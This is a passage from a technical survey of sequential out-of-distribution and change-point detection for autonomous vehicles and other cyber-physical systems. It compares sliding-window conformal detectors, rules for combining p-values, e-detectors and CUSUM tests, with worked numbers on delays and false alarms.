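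The same article also reports tests on recorded drives from Ford's autonomous-vehicle dataset, where window length made little difference. The training drive was on a freeway in cloudy weather and the OOD recordings came from sunny residential streets, so the change was probably abrupt. At seven frames a second, SVDD delays ranged from 10.62 to 12.58 frames for a window of 10, from 11.24 to 12.68 for 15 and from 10.14 to 11.66 for 20. None of these settings caused a false alarm in 50 in-distribution recordings. The window lengths therefore can't be compared fairly, because lower thresholds might also have caused no false alarms and cut the delay by a different amount for each window length.

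A second difficulty is that the formula ignores how correlation between p-values affects long windows. If the p-values were independent, M would average 1, so log M would exceed 16 on average at most once in about 8.9 million looks. Yet the 20-frame window with that threshold raised a false alarm in one of the 108 in-distribution episodes, which contain only some 15,000 looks in total. Low p-values evidently come in runs, so a designer has to set the threshold from recorded driving rather than from the formula.

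The comparison between the two versions also does not isolate the effect of the window. In one episode, a speed-limit sign raised the autoencoder's statistic because the autoencoder reconstructed it poorly, but the sign hardly affected the SVDD version. The 2020 paper attributed this difference to the sliding window, while the 2022 article said it was because SVDD does not reconstruct images.

The 2022 article also describes detectors that give more weight to the parts of an image that most influence the driving model's output, which makes them less sensitive to harmless changes. This weighting lengthened the delay slightly, from 13.29 to 14.32 frames for the 20-frame SVDD window, because light rain barely affects the distance estimate.

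### Windows that reveal the order of frames

Reordering the frames in a window leaves M unchanged, so a detector that multiplies single-frame p-values cannot detect a frozen camera. If the repeated frame has a p-value of 0.4, ten copies give ten p-values of 0.4 and no alarm. Kaur and colleagues created such faults by picking a random frame in each of 27 simulated drives and repeating it until the end. The autoencoder version of Cai and Koutsoukos's detector performed poorly on these faults.

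CODiT, their own detector, scores the whole window at once. It first applies one of five transformations to the clip, chosen at random: doubling the speed by skipping every second frame, shuffling the frames, reversing them, reversing only the second half, or leaving the clip unchanged. A network trained on ordinary clips then assigns a probability to each of the five. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the transformation CODiT applied, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3.

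When the camera freezes, this network cannot tell which of the five alterations was applied, because shuffling or reversing sixteen identical frames leaves the clip unchanged. The best any network can do is assign each alteration a probability of one fifth, so the score averages at least ln 5, or about 1.6. On ordinary clips the score can be close to zero, because traffic moving backwards or in jumps is easy to recognise.

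Skids are subtler because a still image may show only a car at an angle to the road, which also happens in a normal turn. A sequence of images shows the car sliding sideways, and the network tends to make more errors on such unfamiliar motion. Kaur and colleagues tested CODiT on 34 recordings of straight driving and 100 of skids. AUROC was 91 per cent with a network trained to recognise five alterations, compared with 85 to 88 per cent for networks trained on only three.

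CODiT computes one p-value for each of *n* random alterations and combines them by Fisher's method. If *n* p-values are independent and uniform, −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. With *t* for their product, the combined p-value is

$$p_{\text{comb}} = t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

Two p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056, and four combine to 0.018. The detector raises an alarm when the combined value falls below the chosen false-alarm rate. Both *n* in this formula and N in the autoencoder version count repeated measurements of the same input, but in CODiT that input is a window of 16 frames.

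The false-alarm guarantee requires the *n* p-values to be independent. Kaur and colleagues draw the alterations and held-out windows independently, but all *n* p-values come from the same input window, so an unusually difficult clip could lower them together. In their tests on straight driving with five p-values, the false-alarm rate matched the chosen rate on average when they used about 862 held-out windows. With only 14, it was much lower than the chosen rate, which makes the detector less sensitive.

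CODiT reports delays only for weather and darkness. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per window, its mean delay was zero on fog and snow and 1.41 windows at night. Delay is measured from the first OOD window, so the delay in frames depends on how many OOD frames a window needs to count as OOD. If all 16 frames must be OOD, a delay of zero means an alarm on the sixteenth OOD frame, three quarters of a second after the first at 20 frames a second. Each pass through the network took about three milliseconds, so computing 20 p-values one after another would take about 60 milliseconds.

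Kaur and colleagues tried CODiT with only three window lengths, 16, 18 and 20. On skids, it performed well at all three. They also tested it on walking records, with healthy people as in-distribution and patients with neurodegenerative diseases as OOD. The table shows the AUROC for each disease.

| Disease | Window of 16 | Window of 18 | Window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 68.62% | 79.61% | 80.69% |
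| Parkinson's disease | 85.38% | 84.25% | 84.40% |
| Huntington's disease | 94.17% | 95.42% | 93.74% |

The longer windows clearly helped with only one disease. Even that gain is uncertain, because the in-distribution test data came from five people and each disease group had nine records.

### Later rules for combining correlated evidence

Fisher's method is unsuitable for p-values from consecutive frames, because correlated frames make the combined evidence look stronger than it is. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, replaced it with the harmonic mean, which does not require independence. For *n* p-values with equal weights it is

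$$p_{\text{agg}} = \frac{n}{1/p_1 + \cdots + 1/p_n}.$$

The detector compares this value with a cut-off calculated from the window length and the chosen false-alarm rate. Each frame's score is its distance from the most similar stored training image, which the method calls a memory.

The choice of rule changes what a window can detect. The following table shows the combined value for two invented windows of six frames.

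| p-values in the window | Fisher's method | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| One of 0.001 and five of 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.006 |

Fisher's method combines six mildly unusual frames into strong evidence. One extreme frame dominates the harmonic mean, which treats repeated mild evidence as no stronger than a single mildly unusual frame. A longer window dilutes the extreme frame. Increasing the number of ordinary frames alongside it from five to 19 raises the harmonic mean from 0.006 to 0.019. This dilution helps explain why longer windows caused fewer false alarms in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

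Yang and colleagues tested a six-frame window on 100 simulated drives from the same braking system, 74 of them with heavy rain. The detector found all 74 with a mean delay of zero and raised no false alarms on the other 26. The labels made this easier, because the training drives had rain levels of 0 to 10 but a test drive counted as OOD only above 20, so rain between those levels was already unfamiliar to the detector before the official change point. On snowy drives the mean delay was 6.0 frames, which Yang and colleagues attribute to waiting for a complete window before the first decision. The autoencoder version of Cai and Koutsoukos's detector took 1.29 frames on the same snowy drives and missed none, but it had zero power on snow in Kaur and colleagues' tests. The two groups trained it on different simulated drives and evaluated it differently, one by drive and the other by window,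 so its delay in one paper is a poor guide to its delay in another.

In their second study, which used a small self-driving car with a laser scanner for measuring distances, longer windows did not give earlier alarms. Reflective surfaces distorted some scans, and 55 of the 236 test recordings ended in a crash. With a window of 10 scans and a false-alarm setting of 0.001, the detector warned of 91 per cent of the crashes, on average 24.5 scans ahead, but 41 per cent of its warnings were not followed by a crash. With a window of 20 scans and a setting of 0.0005, it warned of 75 per cent of the crashes, on average 13.7 scans ahead, and the share of unfounded warnings fell to 18 per cent. The stricter setting explains part of the difference, but in a wider range of tests, longer windows also reduced both correct and unfounded crash warnings.

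Detectors that catch the same attacks can differ in how long before a crash they do so. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on lines painted on the road to steer a self-driving car off course, and detected all 105 attacks. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test, the autoencoder version again detected every attack, but on average only 21 frames before the crash, or about two seconds at 10 frames a second. Their own detector, with a window of 10, also detected every attack, on average 60 frames, or six seconds, before the crash.

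All these guarantees cover a single window, but a recording contains many overlapping ones. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to give one decision for a recording of any length. The extended method computes Fisher's combined p-value for each sliding window and merges these values. The paper compares merging by the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means and by the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows.

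The merging rule determines whether a late change can still trigger an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the Bonferroni method requires at least one window to have a p-value below 0.0005 in a recording of 100 windows, or below 0.00005 in a recording of 1,000. The arithmetic mean can miss a change that affects only a few windows. Twice the mean is a valid p-value under any dependence, so the mean must fall below 0.025 for the same false-alarm rate. If only the last 10 of 100 windows are OOD, the 90 ordinary ones keep the mean near 0.45, which is too high to trigger an alarm. The extension guarantees the false-alarm rate for one verdict on a recording. Checking again after every new frame requires further correction.

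### Windows that supply context

By 2025, some detectors used a window to give the network context and a separate rule to accumulate evidence. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* describes a detector for crowds in which each person carries motion sensors. An autoencoder trained on normal movement reconstructs each person's last *w* readings, but the detector keeps only the error for the newest reading and uses the earlier ones as context. At each time step, it summarises the errors across the crowd, for example by their mean or variance, and passes the result to a CUSUM, so evidence can build up for longer than *w* readings.

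This design can also give a score from the start of a stream, because the detector fills the rest of the window with copies of the first reading until *w* readings have arrived. However, the copies make the first window look like data from a person standing still. At this stage, the SVDD version of Cai and Koutsoukos's detector uses random p-values instead, and the detector of Yang and colleagues gives no output.

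## Setting the alarm threshold when the stream is tested continuously

A detector that tests the stream 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. At a false-alarm rate of α = 0.001 per test, it raises an average of 72 false alarms an hour on in-distribution data. Overlap between windows changes how these false alarms are spread over the hour but not their average number, because expected counts add whether or not the tests are independent.

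Because overlapping windows share most of their frames, false-alarm looks tend to come in runs, and the driver hears one long alarm instead of several short ones. At z = 3, α is 0.00135, which means 97 false-alarm looks an hour. Noonan's simulated run lengths of 1,550 looks for a window of 10 and 5,085 for a window of 50 correspond to about 46 and 14 separate alarms an hour. An average alarm therefore contains two false-alarm looks with the shorter window and seven with the longer one. Even 14 alarms an hour is one every four minutes, and most drivers would switch the detector off.

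### Why a guarantee for one window does not cover a journey

Suppose a conformal detector guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 0.001 for each one-second window. An hour contains 3,600 non-overlapping windows. If they are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm in the hour is 97 per cent.

The guarantee also averages over all the held-out sets the designer might have collected, but a car uses the same set at every look. If a detector raises an alarm when a frame scores higher than all 999 held-out frames, α averages 0.001 across held-out sets. In about one set in 20, however, the highest held-out score is low enough to push α above 0.003. A car with such a set averages more than 216 false-alarm looks per hour, and driving for longer does not lower that average.

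Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated how repeated checks affect the error rate. They drew up to 1,000 zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true mean in 10 per cent of samples. The bound matched this rate when they checked it once at a fixed sample size. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it exceeded the true mean at least once soon passed 10 per cent.

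One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways, with a look after every 25 observations. One scheme gives half the total to the first look, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. By the hundredth look, the bound must lie 11.7 standard errors below the sample mean. This multiple grows as fast as the standard error shrinks, so the bound never gets closer to the mean, however much data arrives. The other scheme makes the share at look *i* proportional to 1/i² and needs only 4.4 standard errors at the hundredth look. Both lose power because they do not account for the data that successive looks have in common.

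### Three ways to state the false-alarm requirement

A designer can limit the false-alarm rate per look, the average run length to false alarm, or the probability of any false alarm within a stated time. The following table gives the threshold for one example of each, using the Gaussian moving average with 20 looks a second and a sudden shift of δ = 1. The last two thresholds assume that looks are independent, which overestimates the risk of false alarms when windows of independent scores overlap.

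| Requirement | α | Threshold z | Shortest window whose mean reaches z | Changed samples needed, window of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false-alarm look in 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 10 | 20 |
| Average run length of one hour | 0.000014 | 4.19 | 18 | 27 |
| 1% chance of any false alarm in one hour | 0.00000014 | 5.14 | 27 | 33 |

The last requirement allows only 1/7,200 as many false alarms as the first, but with a window of 40 it adds just 13 frames, or 0.65 seconds, to the detection delay, because the delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer.

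How to limit false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If false alarms come at a constant rate, an average run length of one hour means a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given hour. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the car slow down for a moment, but if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway, the designer should limit the probability of any false alarm during the journey.

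Strict limits on false alarms are difficult to verify. The table assumes that scores follow a Gaussian distribution far into its tail, where real scores seldom do. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a false alarm is below 1 per cent an hour, a designer needs about 300 hours of in-distribution driving without a false alarm, far more than the 13 minutes Cai and Koutsoukos had.

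### Betting against the training distribution

Martingale methods take the threshold from a theorem, so the designer does not have to estimate how often extreme scores occur. A nonnegative martingale, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, never falls below zero, and its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If the fortune M starts at 1, Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a level *c*:

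$$\Pr(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose every gambler stops on reaching *c*. The game is fair, so their average final fortune cannot exceed 1. If a share *q* of them reach *c*, that share contributes at least *qc* to the average, so *q* can be at most 1/*c*.

In a detector, the gambler bets that the next p-value will be low. Suppose that on in-distribution data the p-values are independent and fall below 0.1 one time in ten. The gambler stakes 40 per cent of the fortune on each frame, and a win pays back ten times the stake. A low p-value then multiplies the fortune by 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, and any other p-value multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the game is fair. Three low p-values in a row raise the fortune from 1 to 97, and a fourth raises it to 448. If the alarm threshold is 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most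 1 per cent over the whole life of the detector, even if the fortune is checked after every frame. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

If the stream is OOD and half the p-values are below 0.1, the logarithm of the gambler's fortune rises by about 0.51 per frame and reaches ln 100 after roughly nine frames. On clean frames it falls by about 0.31 per frame, so the detector responds later the longer the car has driven in clear weather. After one minute of clear weather, the fortune has shrunk to about e⁻³⁶⁹, and it then takes 735 frames of rain, or 37 seconds, to reach 100.

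### Restarting the evidence

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this problem by starting a new bet with a fortune of 1 at every frame and adding up the current fortunes of all the bets. Bets started long before the change have lost nearly all their money, but the bet started at the first wet frame has no earlier losses.

An e-detector is any nonnegative statistic M that satisfies

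$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

on in-distribution data for every stopping rule τ, where a stopping rule may use only the data so far. The gamblers' total meets this condition, since on average they hold no more than the number of units they brought in. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when M reaches γ. At that moment M is at least γ, so E[τ] is at least γ too, and the average run length to false alarm is at least γ looks. The proof needs no Gaussian assumption and no simulation.

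The detector only needs to track the gamblers' total fortune, M. When a new frame multiplies every fortune by L, the total becomes L × (M + 1). Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM version, in which M is the largest single fortune and is updated to L × max(M, 1). The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so at the same threshold it raises an alarm at least as early. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when γ is the only threshold the designer can justify.

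The table shows approximate delays, in frames, for the betting example. Each delay is the required growth in the logarithm of the fortune divided by the logarithm's average growth per frame.

| Rule | False-alarm guarantee | Change after 1 minute | Change after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, alarm at 100 | At most 1% ever | 735 | 21,800 |
| New gambler at each look, alarm at 72,000 | Average run of at least one hour | 22 | 22 |
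| New gambler at each look, alarm at 7.2 million | At most 1% in the first hour | 31 | 31 |
| New gamblers with ever smaller fortunes, alarm at 100 | At most 1% ever | 37 | 50 |

In the last rule, gambler *j* starts with 1/(j(j + 1)), so the starting fortunes add up to 1. Ville's inequality then applies to their combined fortune, but later gamblers have less to bet with. Shin and colleagues note that the delay under such a rule typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so its worst-case average has no upper limit. For a car that restarts its detector at each journey, the third rule gives nearly the same protection with a constant delay.

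Large bets on very low p-values gain little when rain is light. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a designer can average detectors that make small and large bets without losing the false-alarm guarantee.

Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins from the 2010–11 season to 2017–18. They assumed only that a margin never exceeds 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. They had to specify this normal level, but not how margins vary from game to game. They set the threshold at 1,000 to ensure an average run length of at least 1,000 games, and the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases in which the distributions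 before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class of models.

### Conformal test martingales and correlated frames

A conformal test martingale bets on conformal p-values. The standard version computes each p-value by comparing the new score with all earlier scores in the stream, breaking ties at random. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform, and the wealth from fair bets on them is a martingale. This holds only if the bets are chosen using the earlier p-values and not the raw data. Shin and colleagues note that the run-length guarantee still holds under this restriction.

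New scores join the comparison set, so changed data gradually stops looking unusual. If rain starts after 50 clear frames, then by the fiftieth wet frame half the comparison set is wet, and a typical wet frame has a p-value of about 0.25. A detector with few clear frames to compare against will therefore miss the change unless it raises the alarm quickly. A fixed held-out set avoids this, but any error in that set affects all the p-values, so they are no longer independent.

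The sliding martingale of Cai and Koutsoukos multiplies evidence over only the last N frames. It is not actually a martingale, since the oldest factor drops out at each look, so Ville's inequality does not apply. If the p-values are independent and uniform, however, it is an e-detector, because it equals the fortune of the gambler who entered N frames ago, which cannot exceed the total held by all gamblers. A threshold of 16 on its logarithm would then guarantee an average run length of at least 8.9 million looks, or 123 hours at 20 frames a second.

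Correlated frames break this guarantee. The game is fair only if the expected factor is at most 1 given everything seen so far, not just on average over all frames. Suppose that in-distribution scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and that the last score was two standard deviations above the mean. The next score will probably be high as well. The factor 0.5/√p then has an expected value of about 3.1, so the gambler's fortune is expected to grow even during ordinary driving.

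In the extreme case, all 20 frames in a window have the same p-value. The logarithm of the sliding martingale then exceeds 16 whenever that p-value is below about 0.05, which happens at 5 per cent of looks instead of one in 8.9 million. Real video lies in between, which would explain the false alarm that Cai and Koutsoukos recorded at this threshold.

Betting only on widely spaced frames, such as every tenth, reduces the correlation but delays detection. In the betting example, an average run length of one hour would then need a threshold of only 7,200, but reaching it would take about 17 or 18 bets, or nearly nine seconds instead of one. Betting on the part of each score that earlier scores do not predict is probably better, provided the prediction model is accurate.

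### Monitoring errors instead of inputs

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that conformal test martingales respond to any departure from independent, identically distributed data, even one that leaves accuracy unchanged. Their method instead monitors the model's risk, which is its average loss, such as the share of wrong predictions. It computes an upper confidence bound on the risk from held-out data from the training distribution, and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is anytime-valid, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

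They tested this on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy, even though these shifts look harmless to people. In a second test on photographs with three levels of fog, only the heaviest fog consistently did so. An input-based detector with enough data could have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

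The method has two drawbacks for a sequential detector. It needs true labels, immediately or after a delay, and a camera on the road rarely receives any. (Trajectory forecasts are an exception, because the vehicles' actual paths soon become known.) It also averages the risk from the start of deployment, which delays detection of a later change. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5 to 25 per cent and the tolerance is 10 points. The running average passes 15 per cent only when the car has driven as long after the change as before it. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, dating back to Lorden, that starts a separate test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of them does. This puts a lower bound on the average run length to a false alarm instead of limiting the probability of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection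 scheme to the same problem, with an expected delay that is shorter for larger rises in risk.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the need for labels. At each step in its main experiments, the monitor receives one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model guesses the missing labels. In simplified form, the risk estimate for one step is

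$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(R_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where a tilde marks a loss computed with guessed labels. The bracket corrects for mistakes in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. The weight η sets how far the monitor relies on the guesses, and it may depend only on earlier data. Good guesses reduce the variance of the estimate and so raise the lower bound sooner. A larger η also widens the range of possible values, which loosens the bound, so the guesses have to be good enough to make up for this.

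On photographs with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the period. When a language model received harder questions from step 200, its risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The guessed labels shortened the delay after the crossing by 20 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. This is useful where people must supply the labels, but the remaining delays are long, even though the default settings allow a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm.

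The study found that short windows suit abrupt changes and long windows suit gradual ones. This makes sense, because after an abrupt change old data are a poor guide to how far the guesses can be trusted. But the finding concerns only the window of recent data used to choose η, while the risk estimate always uses data going back to the first step. It is therefore only indirect evidence about how many observations a detector should average before raising an alarm.

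### How a cautious threshold can hide a good score

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a trained program lands by firing its engines. Each test flight had up to 500 steps, and one of nine faults began at step 166. The paper reports AUROC and detection delay, using 20 flights per fault. Its AUROC compares scores after the fault with scores from fault-free flights at the same steps, because some scores rise towards the end of a normal flight.

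One of the faults replaced the recorded observations with earlier ones, as a slow sensor link would. Two detectors gave contrasting results.

| Detector | AUROC | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.697 | 322.8 steps |
| Time-series features | 0.533 | 72.6 steps |

PEDM uses several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) calls PEDM the state of the art. The other detector summarises a rolling window by statistics such as its mean, variance and slope.

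PEDM's threshold was the highest score in held-out fault-free data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. A maximum depends on a single extreme observation and rises as the held-out set grows. Mittag and colleagues explain that many of PEDM's scores were higher than fault-free scores from the same step but below this threshold.

The mean delay also depends on how delays and misses are counted. Each delay runs from the start of the fault to the first threshold crossing after it, and a flight without a crossing counts as 334 steps, the number remaining when the fault starts. PEDM's mean of 322.8 steps could result from 19 misses and one alarm 110 steps after the fault, so it reflects how often PEDM missed the fault more than its typical delay. Under another fault that altered the effect of one engine, PEDM's mean was exactly 334 because it raised no alarm after the fault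 in any of the 20 flights.

Threshold crossings before the fault do not count against a detector, so one that raised an alarm at every step would have a delay of zero. Random alarms at 1.3 per cent of tests, independent of each other and of the fault, would give a mean delay of about 73 steps, the same as the time-series detector's. That detector had an AUROC of 0.533, so much of its apparent speed may well be due to chance. For the altered engine, the fastest detector was a CUSUM with an AUROC of 0.470, which is worse than guessing. The released result files include alarm rates on fault-free flights, but the paper does not account for them when it compares delays.

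A fair comparison would first give both detectors the same false-alarm rate. The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of the result. If scores have equal spread before and after the change, PEDM's AUROC of 0.697 corresponds to a shift of δ = 0.73, and the time-series detector's 0.533 to δ = 0.12. At α = 0.001, the shortest window whose mean reaches the threshold is about 18 steps for PEDM. For the time-series detector it is about 700, more than twice the length of the flight after the fault. Correlation between steps would lengthen both windows, but matching the false-alarm rates would probably still reverse the detectors' ranking.

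Lowering PEDM's threshold without accumulating evidence would not be enough. A threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of its scores after the observation fault would also flag 85 per cent of fault-free scores. The case for a lower threshold is stronger for a fault that exaggerated every movement of the spacecraft, where catching 95 per cent of scores would mean flagging 17 per cent of fault-free ones. PEDM's AUROC for that fault was 0.927, compared with 0.899 for the time-series detector, but its mean delay was 297 steps, compared with the time-series detector's 27.

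## Cumulative tests that need no fixed window

A moving average works best when its length suits the change, but the designer seldom knows the change in advance. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, has no window length to set. It adds up the evidence for a change and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. But the designer has to describe the distribution of scores both before and after the change.

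### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

Let f be the probability density of a score before the change and g its density after it. The logarithm of g(x)/f(x) is positive when a score x is more likely after the change than before it, and negative when x is less likely. All logarithms here are natural.

Suppose the change came at observation k. Earlier scores have density f whether or not the change happened, so they cancel out of the comparison. The evidence for a change at k is the sum of the log ratios from k up to the present. Since k is unknown, the detector uses the start that gives the largest sum:

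$$\max_{1 \le k \le t}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t} \log\frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)}.$$

There is no need to try every start. The largest sum ending at observation t either extends the largest sum ending at t − 1 or begins afresh at t, and beginning afresh is better whenever the old sum is negative. This gives

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that the two forms raise the alarm at the same observation for any positive threshold. If the gamblers' bets are likelihood ratios, the largest-fortune rule of Shin and colleagues is the same test, and S is the logarithm of the largest fortune.

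For Gaussian scores whose mean jumps from 0 to δ, the log ratio is δx − δ²/2. With δ = 1 it is x − 0.5, so every score above 0.5 is evidence for a change. The table uses ten invented scores, with a change at observation 5 and an alarm threshold of 4.

| Observation | Score x | Evidence, x − 0.5 | S | Observations since the last reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
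| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6 |

At observation 3 the sum would fall to −0.2, so it resets, and the high score at observation 2 no longer counts. The low score at observation 7 lowers the sum but does not bring it back to zero. The alarm at observation 10 therefore uses the six scores since the last reset. Adding the evidence from all ten would give only 3.8, below the threshold.

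The observations since the last reset act as a window whose length depends on the data. On clear frames, S loses 0.5 per frame on average and keeps returning to zero, so the window stays short. After the change, S gains 0.5 per frame on average, and the window grows until the alarm.

The reset also limits how much earlier observations can delay an alarm. Unusually clean frames before a downpour can hold down a moving average and delay its alarm, but they can't push S below zero. The delay is therefore longest when the change comes while S is at zero. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) point out in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* that the worst-case delay is the same for every change point. A designer can measure it by running the detector on streams that are OOD from the first observation.

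### The smallest possible delay

After the change, S rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of g from f,

$$I = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\right].$$

A threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length to false alarm of at least γ, by the same argument as for e-detectors. Climbing to log γ in steps that average I takes about log γ / I observations. Lorden proved in 1971 that for large γ no detector can do appreciably better. Among all detectors with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest worst-case delay satisfies

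$$\text{smallest worst-case delay} \sim \frac{\log\gamma}{I} \quad \text{as } \gamma \to \infty,$$

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The theorem assumes independent observations, one permanent change, and known densities f and g. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of Lorden's early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

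In 1986 George Moustakides proved, under the same assumptions, that a CUSUM whose threshold makes the average run length exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay of any detector for every γ, not just large ones. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) relies on an alternative proof that Ritov published in 1990.

Both results use Lorden's worst-case measure. Under Pollak's milder measure, CUSUM is still optimal to first order, but the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has a stronger guarantee. It corresponds to adding up all the gamblers' fortunes instead of taking the largest. As γ grows, its delay exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of observations, according to Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*.

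For a Gaussian shift of δ = 1, I is 1/2, and Lorden's leading term is 13.8 samples at γ = 1,000 and 27.0 at γ = 720,000. At 20 frames a second, γ = 720,000 means one false alarm every ten hours on average. Making false alarms 720 times rarer roughly doubles the delay. Halving the shift quadruples both leading terms.

These leading terms are not forecasts of the delay at a finite γ. A standard approximation for Gaussian scores gives the mean number of observations before an alarm as

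$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - \frac{d}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{h}{d} + 1.166,$$

where h is the threshold, d is the shift for which the designer built the test and δ is the actual shift. The term 1.166 allows for S jumping past its boundaries instead of landing on them. Setting δ = 0 gives the average run length to false alarm, and setting δ to the actual shift gives the worst-case mean delay.

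| γ | Shift | Lorden's leading term | Approximate CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 55 | 31 |
| 720,000 | 1 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| 720,000 | 0.5 | 108 | 83 |

The delays are shorter because log γ is a higher threshold than necessary. At δ = 1, a threshold of log 1,000, or 6.9, gives an average run length of about 6,400 observations, while a threshold of about 5.1 is enough for 1,000. The resulting delay of 10.5 observations is, by Moustakides's theorem, the smallest worst-case delay possible at γ = 1,000, apart from approximation error. Halving the shift at this γ roughly triples the delay instead of quadrupling it.

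These figures are not comparable with the crossing times for moving averages, such as 10 samples for a window of 10 at δ = 1. The crossing times are calculated at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per look, which does not correspond to an average run length of 1,000 when windows overlap. They are also the times at which the expected mean reaches the threshold, whereas the CUSUM figures are mean delays after the worst possible history. At the average run length of 1,550 looks that Noonan found for a window of 10, no detector can have a worst-case mean delay below about 11 observations for δ = 1, however early its expected mean crosses the threshold.

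### Correlated observations

In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's result to dependent observations. Each log ratio then uses the densities of the next score conditional on all earlier scores. CUSUM remains optimal to first order if the average log ratio after the change settles at a positive value I and does not deviate too far from it. But Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the simple recursion usually fails, so the detector has to check each possible change time separately.

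In the autoregressive model of camera scores, with a correlation of φ = 0.9 between neighbouring frames and δ = 1, the first changed frame contributes evidence of 2.6 on average, and each later frame only 0.026. Every possible start therefore needs its own sum, because a frame's evidence depends on whether it is the first after the change. The long-run rate of 0.026 is 1/19 of the rate for independent frames, so Lorden's leading term is 19 times as long. At γ = 720,000, it is about 510 frames, or 26 seconds of video.

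### A CUSUM built for the wrong change

A designer who doesn't know the shift can build the test for a guess, d. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because it depends only on f, but the delay changes. After the change, S now rises on average by d(δ − d/2) per observation. As a share of the best possible rate, δ²/2, this is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

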